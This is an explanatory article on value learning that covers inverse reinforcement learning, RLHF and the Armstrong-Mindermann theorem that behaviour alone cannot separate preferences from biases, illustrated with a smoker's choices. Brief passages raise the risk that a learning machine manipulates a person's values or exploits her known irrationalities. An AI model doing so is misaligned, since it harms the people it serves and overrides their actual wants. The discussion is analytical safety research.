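# Design choices in learning a human utility function for value alignment

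## What has to be decided before a machine can learn what a person wants?

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that studies how a machine can find out what a person wants and then act on it. The result is usually a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state or history of the world a number, with higher numbers for what the person prefers more. Researchers want machines to learn this rule because people are bad at writing it down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple hand-written rule captures the task only roughly, so the robot may score well on it without doing what its owner had in mind.

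The rule has to be inferred from evidence about the person, and that evidence can conflict. A smoker may say she wants to quit but buy a pack most days. If her purchases show her preference, she prefers to smoke, and her talk of quitting is politeness or self-deception. If her words show it, she prefers to quit and the purchases are lapses. She may also want both things, at different times or in different ways. The example is adapted from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), which points out that a model could predict such a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values. More purchase records would improve the model's predictions but wouldn't establish which interpretation is right.

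Economists faced a version of this problem long before computer scientists did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the 1930s they tried to separate the concept of utility from pleasure, but still treated preferences as real mental evaluations, not just as after-the-fact explanations of behaviour. In the modern theory, the preference ordering comes first, and the theorist constructs numbers to represent it. A utility function can therefore represent the smoker's ordering, but somebody has to find out what that ordering is some other way.

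### Learning a reward from behaviour or from comparisons

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe the standard setup in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function scores individual states, actions or transitions between states, which makes it the step-by-step counterpart of a utility function. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

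A policy specifies what an agent does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in every situation. "At the kiosk after work, buy a pack five days in seven" is part of the smoker's policy. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into her policy. A planner that always finds the best action and one that gives in to cravings can produce quite different behaviour from the same reward function.

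Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The word "optimal" is an assumption about the planner, and for the smoker it means the method returns a reward function under which buying cigarettes is the best thing she could do. A designer could skip the reward function and train a machine to copy her actions, a technique called behaviour cloning, but the machine would buy cigarettes too. With a reward function, a machine could pursue the same ends in situations she has never faced, perhaps by better means than hers, but this is an advantage only if the ends are right.

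Other methods learn from people's judgements instead of their actions. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers while the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models uses the same approach. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes three stages. Developers fine-tune a model on good example responses, train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned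 model.

### From rewards to choices

Whether the data are actions or comparisons, a learning method needs a formula linking reward to choice. The usual one is the Boltzmann formula, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to bring many kinds of human feedback under one scheme. In its simple form, the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ is

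$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit she picks only the best. A person who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational: better options are likelier, but never certain. With two options, $a$ and $b$, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

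$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(a) - r(b)])}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters here. Adding ten to both would change nothing.

Suppose the smoker passes a kiosk every day and buys a pack on five days out of seven. The odds are 2.5 to 1 for buying, so with $\beta = 1$ the reward for buying exceeds the reward for not buying by $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. Now suppose somebody asks her several times whether she would rather be a smoker or a non-smoker next year, and she answers "non-smoker" nine times in ten. The same formula puts not smoking ahead by $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. Both calculations are correct, though they favor opposite choices. The value of $\beta$ is also a guess. At $\beta = 0.5$, the kiosk gap doubles to 1.83 and the formula fits her purchases equally well.

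Part of the conflict comes from what she was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues treat a comparison and a demonstration as the same kind of choice from different sets of options. In a comparison, the person sees both options. In a demonstration, the set contains every course of action she could have taken. Nobody lists these, so the designer has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about what she wants. At the kiosk, the alternative to buying a pack may be an evening of withdrawal. If the designer enters the alternative as "life as a non-smoker", the machine will infer from her purchase that she prefers smoking to being a non-smoker, even though that wasn't the choice she faced.

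Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula as the least committal guess about a person who, on average, comes within a fixed margin of the best available reward. That is a sensible default when mistakes are scattered. But if the smoker is making mistakes, nearly all of them are in the same direction, and Evans and colleagues argue that human departures from the optimum are often systematic in this way.

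### Four decisions

Before any data arrive, a designer has already made several choices. Every method involves four of them, even if no one states them.

The behavioural model is the assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. Evans and colleagues show that changing it can reverse which preference seems more likely from the same observations. Their model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which the pull of a reward rises steeply as it comes close. A person who discounts like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In their simulated town, an agent eats out three times, twice at a donut store and once at a vegetarian café. A model without time inconsistency implies that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. That is only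 a little better than even, but it rises if the designer starts by assuming that random error is less likely.

A designer also has to decide what counts as a preference. It might be a disposition to choose, a considered judgement, or a mental state that choices and judgements reveal only imperfectly. The definition also determines how many preferences there are to find. "I want to quit" could express one preference or several, about health, money and not being controlled by a habit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale.

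Someone must also decide which data the machine learns from, such as till receipts, survey answers or choices between imagined futures. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of course slides on learning from human feedback, warns that behaviour depends on context as well as on the state of mind behind it. In its example, a reviewer's long, detailed report on a scientific paper may reflect expertise or a free afternoon. Similarly, a bad week at work could double the smoker's purchases without changing her opinion of smoking.

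The last decision is the synthesis rule, which combines a person's many preferences, including those that conflict, into one function. The rule determines how much the craving counts against the wish to be rid of it. The two standard methods handle all four decisions as follows.

| Decision | Ordinary IRL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model | People act optimally, or are Boltzmann-rational | Raters choose between two options as the Bradley-Terry model predicts |
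| Definition of a preference | Whatever reward function accounts for the behaviour | A hidden score for each clip or response, which guides the rater's choice |
| Data | Demonstrations | Judgements on pairs |
| Synthesis rule | One reward function has to fit all the behaviour; conflict counts as noise | One reward function has to fit all the judgements; opposite answers cancel |

The synthesis rule is the easiest of these to overlook, because in both methods it is a by-product of fitting a curve. Christiano and colleagues' procedure splits the label evenly between two clips that a rater finds equally good, and discards the pair if the rater cannot compare them. Two opposite answers to the same question have the same effect on the fitted reward as two answers of "equally good". If the smoker chose quitting on Monday and smoking on Tuesday, the method would therefore treat her as indifferent,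 though few smokers who are trying to quit would describe themselves that way.

These answers remain in wide use. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes the Bradley-Terry model as the common link between preferences and rewards when agents learn from stored comparisons. IRL is now also used to train language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) derive an explicit reward from expert demonstrations alone. They train a small classifier to tell the experts' responses from the model's own using a few features of each response. Choosing those features is partly a decision about what a preference is, because the reward cannot include a quality that none of them reflects.

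Other writers divide the subject differently. Raheja and Pochhi sort methods by preference model, by how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and by where the data come from. The Stanford slides have four stages: elicitation, learning, aggregation and deciding when to defer to a preference. Neither scheme has a separate category for defining a preference, which is the first difficulty in the smoker's case.

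### Armstrong's agenda and its four difficulties

The four-part division used here comes from "Research Agenda v0.9" (2019) by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He discussed the agenda that September in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The interview's introduction describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions, the method of learning preferences and the synthesis process.

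Armstrong and a co-author had proved mathematically that observing a person's behaviour cannot reveal both her preferences and her degree of rationality without further assumptions. He therefore looked for preferences in people's internal models of the world, in what a person pictures as the better option even when she says or does something else. His method combines "partial preferences", narrow judgements that each concern a small part of life, into one utility function.

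He wants an adequate synthesis, not an ideal one, because he thinks people are too contradictory for a single correct answer to exist. But the procedure must always produce a result, stay close to the preferences the person started with, and avoid disasters. "Any method has to make a lot of choices", he said in the interview, and he set out to write his own down so that others could see them and object.

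Human values are changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined, which makes them awkward to learn. Armstrong considers all of these problems except underdefinition "relatively easy to deal with".

Values change with mood and over time. The smoker may be resolute after breakfast and not after dinner, so the agenda aims at her preferences at one moment, or over a short period around it. Other people, or the machine itself, can also manipulate values, even if only through the order in which they present information. A machine that learns from the smoker while also advising her could talk her into wants that are easier to satisfy. For this problem, Armstrong refers to his separate work on limiting an AI's influence over its own learning process. Values can also contradict each other, but he observes that few human preferences are exact opposites, so adding them together with suitable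 weights resolves most conflicts. This is the least reassuring of the three answers, because the result for the smoker depends almost entirely on the weights.

Underdefined values are a different problem because there is no preference to find. People express what they want through concepts that combine many features which usually occur together. When only some of those features are present in a new situation, the concept no longer settles what people want. One of Armstrong's examples is an elected leader who starts to act like an autocrat. People could classify this as "tyranny", to be resisted, or as "democracy", to be endured until the next vote. It has features of both, and which one people choose may depend on what they heard first. A more extreme example is a race of people bred to want to be slaves, though they do not enjoy it. Ordinary objections to slavery rely on it being almost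 always involuntary, but these people want it.

The smoker's case has the same weakness. Suppose a company offers her a cigarette that is harmless and free but just as addictive. She wanted to quit for the sake of her health, money and self-control, and the new cigarette addresses the first two concerns but not the third. She may never have asked herself which of them mattered. Observing more of her present life would not help, and asking her now might create the preference the question was meant to discover.

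This is why Armstrong ranks underdefinition as the hardest of the four, and the ranking makes most sense for powerful systems. Software that recommends shops will rarely put people in situations their concepts weren't made for. An AI able to reshape societies, bodies and minds could do so routinely, and Armstrong expects large losses to be more likely than large gains in those situations. He accepts a hugely transformed future as long as familiar moral categories still apply. The world of *Star Trek* meets his condition because its writers built it from concepts their audience already had.

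## Why is behaviour alone not enough to reveal a person's preferences?

A person's behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. An observer can't work out either from her behaviour alone, just as knowing that two numbers add up to ten isn't enough to work out either number. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into the theorem behind Armstrong's agenda.

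The two researchers assume that the observing machine has the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she has never faced, and an accurate model of how the world responds to each action. More observation would not help, because the machine can already predict everything she does. Its remaining task is to split the policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy when $p(R) = \pi$.

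Suppose the smoker buys a pack every working day and walks past the kiosk at weekends, which would account for her five days in seven. She may enjoy smoking on working days and plan well. Or she may want never to smoke but plan badly, giving in whenever work has tired her out. Both combinations of preferences and planning produce the same purchases.

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. One such planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. For example, a smoker's reward could depend only on the number of pigeons on the kiosk roof, if her planner ignores pigeons and buys cigarettes.

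### Three explanations that fit anybody

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy without explaining it. The indifferent planner carries out the policy regardless of reward, so it works with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward and is paired with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and is paired with $-R_\pi$. For the smoker, the rewards are as follows.

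| Pair | Working day: buy | Working day: walk past | Weekend: buy | Weekend: walk past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner, $R_\pi$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy planner, $-R_\pi$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, but a machine trying to help her would act very differently under each. With a reward of zero, the machine has no reason to do anything for her. With $R_\pi$, it would help her carry on as she does now, including her lapses. With $-R_\pi$, it would steer her away from the kiosk on working days and towards it at weekends. It would also work against everything else she does, such as eating lunch.

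### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Researchers already knew that IRL rarely has a unique answer, but the ambiguities they had studied were milder. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separated the ambiguities that matter from those that don't. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets differ only in their scale and zero point, so it doesn't matter which one a machine picks.

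A different ambiguity arises when a person's behaviour in one environment fits two motives. The smoker might go to the kiosk for cigarettes or for a chat with the seller. An observer can find out which by seeing whether the smoker still goes when a vending machine replaces the seller. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who is free to design the environments can recover the reward function, up to a change of units, from a small number of them that grows only logarithmically.

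A more technical ambiguity concerns rewards that cancel out over time. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour in a single environment fixes the reward only up to a "potential" $\Phi$, a number attached to each state. With discount factor $\gamma$, the reward function

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

produces the same behaviour as $r$. The person pays a charge for moving to the next state $s'$ and gets it back, after discounting, one step later. Only a fixed sum that depends on her starting point remains, and that can't influence her choices.

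Changing the environment helps here too. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this ambiguity. Their own algorithm chooses which environment to use next, and it learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. But they assume that the expert is optimal, apart from a known amount of randomness. If that is wrong, their guarantees hold only with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimum. In the smoker's case, the size of that shortfall depends on which of the two readings of her purchases is correct.

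Observing the person in new environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they assume the machine is already given what the person would do in every environment. A second kiosk only adds columns to the table above, and the degenerate pairs match the person's choices there as easily as in the first four.

### How much a machine could lose

The cost of acting on the wrong reward function is called regret. If a machine follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and the person's true reward function is $R$, its regret is

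$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V_R^*$ is the best total reward that any policy could expect and $V_R^{\pi}$ is the total that the machine's policy can expect. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Whatever policy the machine follows,

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\,R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s).$$

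In words, some reward function always exists under which the machine does at least half as badly as it is possible to do.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. A policy's totals under the two always add up to the same amount, so any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. Suppose a machine must either order the smoker's cigarettes or cancel the order, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. If it picks one, it may lose everything, but if it tosses a coin, it expects to lose a half whichever choice is right. No other method has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a related theorem with a similar example. When either of two states might be the valuable one, a policy can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

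This worst-case result depends on every reward function remaining possible. Everitt and colleagues do not find their version surprising, because it allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one. Any sensible learner would start by treating some explanations as more likely than others.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this habit fails when inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

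Any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. The shortest description of a pair therefore can't be much shorter than that of the policy alone. In the other direction, a few lines of code turn a policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner $p_\pi$, the code only has to state "ignore the reward and do this". Putting the two steps together, for every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

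$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. However sensible an explanation is, it can be only slightly simpler than the indifferent one. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are almost as short, since finding the highest or lowest of a list of numbers takes a simple loop.

Reversing a pair adds even less to the program's length. If the planner $-p$ is defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. Suppose the smoker actually wants to quit and gives in when she is tired. In the reversed account, she wants to keep smoking and skilfully defeats that wish except when she is tired. This sounds absurd, but as a program it is only two minus signs longer.

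In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's starting probability. If the reversal adds five bits, for example, the absurd account starts with 1/32 of the true one's probability, or about 3%. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so no observation will reduce that ratio.

Other measures of simplicity also fail to exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude them, though for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs the planner must be able to read the reward function's source code. Requiring only a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and requiring only a simple planner favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three,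 but somebody could build new degenerate pairs that divide the complexity between the two parts.

### What is proved and what is argued

The theorem that any reward function fits any policy is fully proved, as is the compatibility of the three degenerate pairs. The results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the operations that build and reverse these pairs are short. Somebody could invent a language that writes the true pair as "0" and needs pages for every other pair. Description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The assumption is still mild, because ordinary programming languages all make it easy to negate a number or find a maximum.

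Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A sensible pair has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also depends on who is judging. American and Indian observers explained the same acts in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about risk. Armstrong later summarised the point in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* by saying that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does.

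There is a good objection to the conjecture. Physicists explain events by natural laws and initial conditions. They could instead pair an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The informal arguments don't rule out the possibility that wanting and planning really are how a brain produces behaviour. If they are, the shortest program for the smoker's policy would already contain the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs, which have to include that program, would be slightly longer.

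Whether or not the conjecture is true, the reversed pair remains a problem because it is nearly as short as the sensible one. The comparison with physics is also imperfect. Any description that gives the right events is good enough for prediction, but a machine designed to help the smoker also has to identify which part of the description represents what the smoker wants.

### Bidding for chocolate

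Armstrong built a toy model to show how little behaviour alone reveals about a person's preferences, even when all the candidate explanations are sensible. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. She values milk chocolate, her favourite, at €40 and dark chocolate at €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". Hearing 60 raises her bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. She therefore bids €50 or €30 for milk chocolate and €40 or €20 for dark.

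Six different combinations of preferences and biases would produce the same bids. The most obvious is that she prefers milk chocolate and has an anchoring bias, which pulls her bids towards numbers she has just heard. She might instead enjoy naming a price close to the last number, in which case the shift in her bids is a preference and she is perfectly rational. She might also prefer dark chocolate and react to the words, adding €10 for "sweet" and subtracting €10 for "sour". That reaction could again be a bias, or the description could change how much she enjoys the chocolate.

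| Favourite chocolate | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Preference | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Preference | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Preference |
| Dark | Preference | Preference |

When six explanations fit a person's bids equally well, choosing among them takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain. A machine buying that person a present needs at least some of this information.

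One test would be to let her choose the number the auctioneer announces. If she enjoys matching that number, she should ask for 0, because she could then satisfy the taste with a low bid. If she knows about her own bias, she should ask for the price she already has in mind. That choice would make bias look like the better explanation, but an observer could still treat her as fully rational by supposing that she also enjoys hearing her own valuation read out. This seems contrived to anyone who assumes that people want money, spend it fairly efficiently and sometimes try to correct their mistakes. Armstrong thinks those assumptions are true of people, but argues that the bids do not give them to the machine.

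### Where the missing assumptions might come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call such an addition a normative assumption. It is a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation alone cannot supply. They compare the problem with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. It also shows up in the probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, a machine has to average over the possible planners:

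$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

Researchers must choose $P(p)$, the probability of each planner before any data arrive. The Boltzmann formula puts all the probability on one kind of planner, so it is a normative assumption too. Separate theorems address how wrong it can be before the results suffer. Researchers who estimate a decision-maker's errors along with its preferences still have to choose a form for the planner. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models playing games, values each move on the assumption that the player will act optimally in the remaining rounds. A different assumption about planning would give the same move a different value, even with the same preferences.

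People's shared judgements of irrationality are one source of assumptions. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) suggests starting with a small set of labelled examples, such as "the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias". The machine would then generalise from these to preferences and biases that nobody had labelled. A shorter instruction might be to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true, though this works only if the machine already understands the concepts in it.

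What people say and approve of is another source of evidence about their preferences. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, proposed that a machine compare a person's actions with the actions she approves of. Martin argues that the same preferences should underlie both, but that the biases often differ. For example, people discount the future more steeply in what they do than in what they say they want. Differences between what she does and what she approves of would then point to biases, so designers would have to label fewer biases by hand.

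This would probably help with the smoker, whose purchases and answers disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show which of the two is biased. A bias that affects both equally would look like a preference. The idea that wants stay fixed while biases vary is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one, and Martin accepts that some labelling would still be necessary.

A machine might also look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call. An observer who could see her reasoning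 could tell which one she has by checking whether she relied on the odds of the cards or on Bob's manner. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could find this in the code, provided the variable names meant what they seem to mean. With a brain, somebody first has to work out which activity represents which idea. Armstrong's later agenda takes this approach.

Being able to separate people's wants from their mistakes also creates a risk. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and optimise for them, but that a system that knows people's irrationalities can exploit them.

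### Why people seem to manage without trouble

Despite this difficulty, a friend of the smoker's can usually tell what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann say their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. When people agree about what somebody wants, they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People instinctively take a similar stance towards each other, using what Armstrong calls an empathy machine to model other people on themselves. This theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wants to others, makes the sensible explanation of someone's behaviour feel simple, but the same explanation would be long and arbitrary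 for an observer without that ability. A superintelligent AI could read all of Wikipedia, predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view "it would not be wrong."

A commenter called Veedrac objects that preferring a happy life to one of agony is a fact about a person. He compares this to heat, which is objective even though a scale can assign higher numbers to either hotter or colder things. This is a fair reply to the claim that preferences are only an interpretation. The theorem concerns what behaviour can establish, and it leaves open whether there is a further fact in the brain or in experience. But a machine that sees only behaviour has no access to such a fact, and it still has to work out which outcomes the person prefers.

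### Whether language models supply the assumptions

People often write about what they want and where they go wrong, so a machine trained on human writing might acquire the human stance without anyone programming it in. Armstrong described an optimistic and a pessimistic version of this idea in 2020. In the optimistic version, a few labelled examples give the machine a rough notion of a preference, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels.

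In the pessimistic case, labelled examples of preferences and biases do not generalise, because the two are not tidy categories. Anchoring, for example, looks very much like a taste and not at all like hindsight bias or racial bias. The machine would then misclassify cases that the labels don't cover. Reading more text might not correct these errors, since the machine could treat "I wish I could quit" as evidence of a wish or simply as something smokers tend to write.

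Tests of language models give the optimistic version some support. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared predictions from models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a large record of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people actually make. But when the models inferred what somebody wanted from that person's choices, their conclusions correlated closely with those of human judges, who also assume too much rationality. These models are now old, but the result suggests that models trained on text learn much of how humans interpret other people, including the mistakes humans make.

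Other researchers use a language model for only part of the task. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model suggests what a person might prefer and how she would act in each case, and a separate procedure checks these suggestions against her movements between restaurants, some open and some closed. The combined method drew sensible conclusions about her tastes. The language model supplies the assumptions that the theorem requires by proposing only explanations that a human would find plausible.

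Results from household tasks are less encouraging. A later revision of *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models that take both images and text. From demonstrations, the model correctly identified about 63% of preferences between options and 52% of preferences about the order of steps. When people washed fruit before cutting it, the model often missed the brief washing and went straight to the cutting. Some of these errors may come from failing to notice what happened in the scene, though the paper links them to weak theory of mind.

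This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because text is one more kind of behaviour. A designer who trusts a language model's interpretation of a person's preferences is making a normative assumption, one that is much richer than any list of labelled biases and harder to inspect. If Liu and colleagues' finding holds for newer models, the designer's machine would tend to see more intention in behaviour than there is, and would give the smoker's purchases too much weight as evidence that she wants to smoke.

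## How accurate must the assumed model of human choice be?

Nobody expects a behavioural model to match people exactly, so a designer needs to know how much error a learning method can handle. Mathematically, a nearly correct model of how the smoker chooses does not guarantee a nearly correct account of what she wants. Some large errors are harmless, but because some tiny ones can reverse the conclusion, researchers cannot rely on improving the model until the remaining error is tolerable.

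The most complete analysis comes from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They suppose that a person has a true reward function $R^*$ and turns it into behaviour in some way $g$, while the learner believes that she does so in some way $f$. With unlimited observations, the learner settles on a reward function $R_H$ for which

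$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The learner finds a reward function that would have produced the human's behaviour if its model of her were correct. The model is misspecified when $f$ and $g$ differ. The learner tolerates the misspecification if every $R_H$ that solves the equation is close enough to $R^*$.

### Three models of choice

Most IRL methods rely on one of three behavioural models. The optimality model and the Boltzmann-rational model both use $Q^*(s,a)$, the total discounted reward a person can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and makes no mistakes afterwards.

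Under the optimality model, the person takes only the actions with the highest long-run value and chooses among ties with equal probability. The Boltzmann-rational model applies the earlier Boltzmann formula, with long-run value in place of the reward for a single option. Under this model, she plans as if all her later choices will be optimal, even though she can make mistakes at any step.

The third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that she maximises

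$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable her choice is in a given state, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much that unpredictability counts in a plan's favour. As a rough justification, Skalse and Abate suggest that a person with limited attention avoids plans that one mistake would ruin. She may therefore take a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several changes.

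The two noisy models can make different predictions about the same person. Suppose the smoker can go straight home after work, which is worth 10 to her, or go into town, where she can pick either of two cafés worth 9.5 each. With no discounting and with $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set to 1, the Boltzmann-rational model compares 10 with 9.5 and predicts that she goes home about 62% of the time. The entropy model assigns the trip to town a value of $\ln(e^{9.5} + e^{9.5})$, or 10.19, because she gets 9.5 whichever café she picks, and predicts that she goes to town about 55% of the time. Under the entropy model, a person can therefore choose the worse action more often than the better one, which is impossible under the Boltzmann-rational model.

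### What each model leaves open

Even a learner with the correct model of human choice cannot recover every detail of a reward function, because two kinds of change to the function leave both noisy models' predictions unchanged.

One is potential shaping, described earlier, which changes the reward at one step and reverses the change later, scaled up to exactly offset the person's discounting. If her discount factor is 0.5, adding 1 to her reward and subtracting 2 one step later alters none of her choices.

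The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the smoker buys a scratch card that wins half the time. A reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing averages 5, but so does the reverse. Since she controls only whether she buys the card, we cannot tell from her purchases which result she hopes for, as long as the odds stay fixed.

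Skalse and Abate prove that these two changes are the only ones a learner cannot detect when it uses the Boltzmann-rational or entropy model. Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the learner observed her, so if the model is correct, the learner can rank every policy there correctly.

The optimality model narrows down the utility function far less than the Boltzmann model does, because utility functions with the same best actions predict the same behaviour. If the smoker always orders tea, an optimality learner can infer that she prefers tea to coffee and to water, but not which of those two she prefers. If she orders tea 90% of the time, coffee 8% and water 2%, a Boltzmann learner can use the frequencies of her suboptimal choices to rank all three.

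### Which errors the models tolerate

How wrong the assumed model of human choice can be depends on what the learner has to get right. A strict standard requires the learned reward function to rank all policies as the true one does, while a looser standard requires only that both functions have the same best policies.

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification under either standard. It fails the strict standard even when it is correct, except in the trivial case of a single state with two actions. It fails the looser standard whenever it is wrong, because a learner that assumes optimality treats whatever the person does as best for her, and so identifies her best policy only if she follows it.

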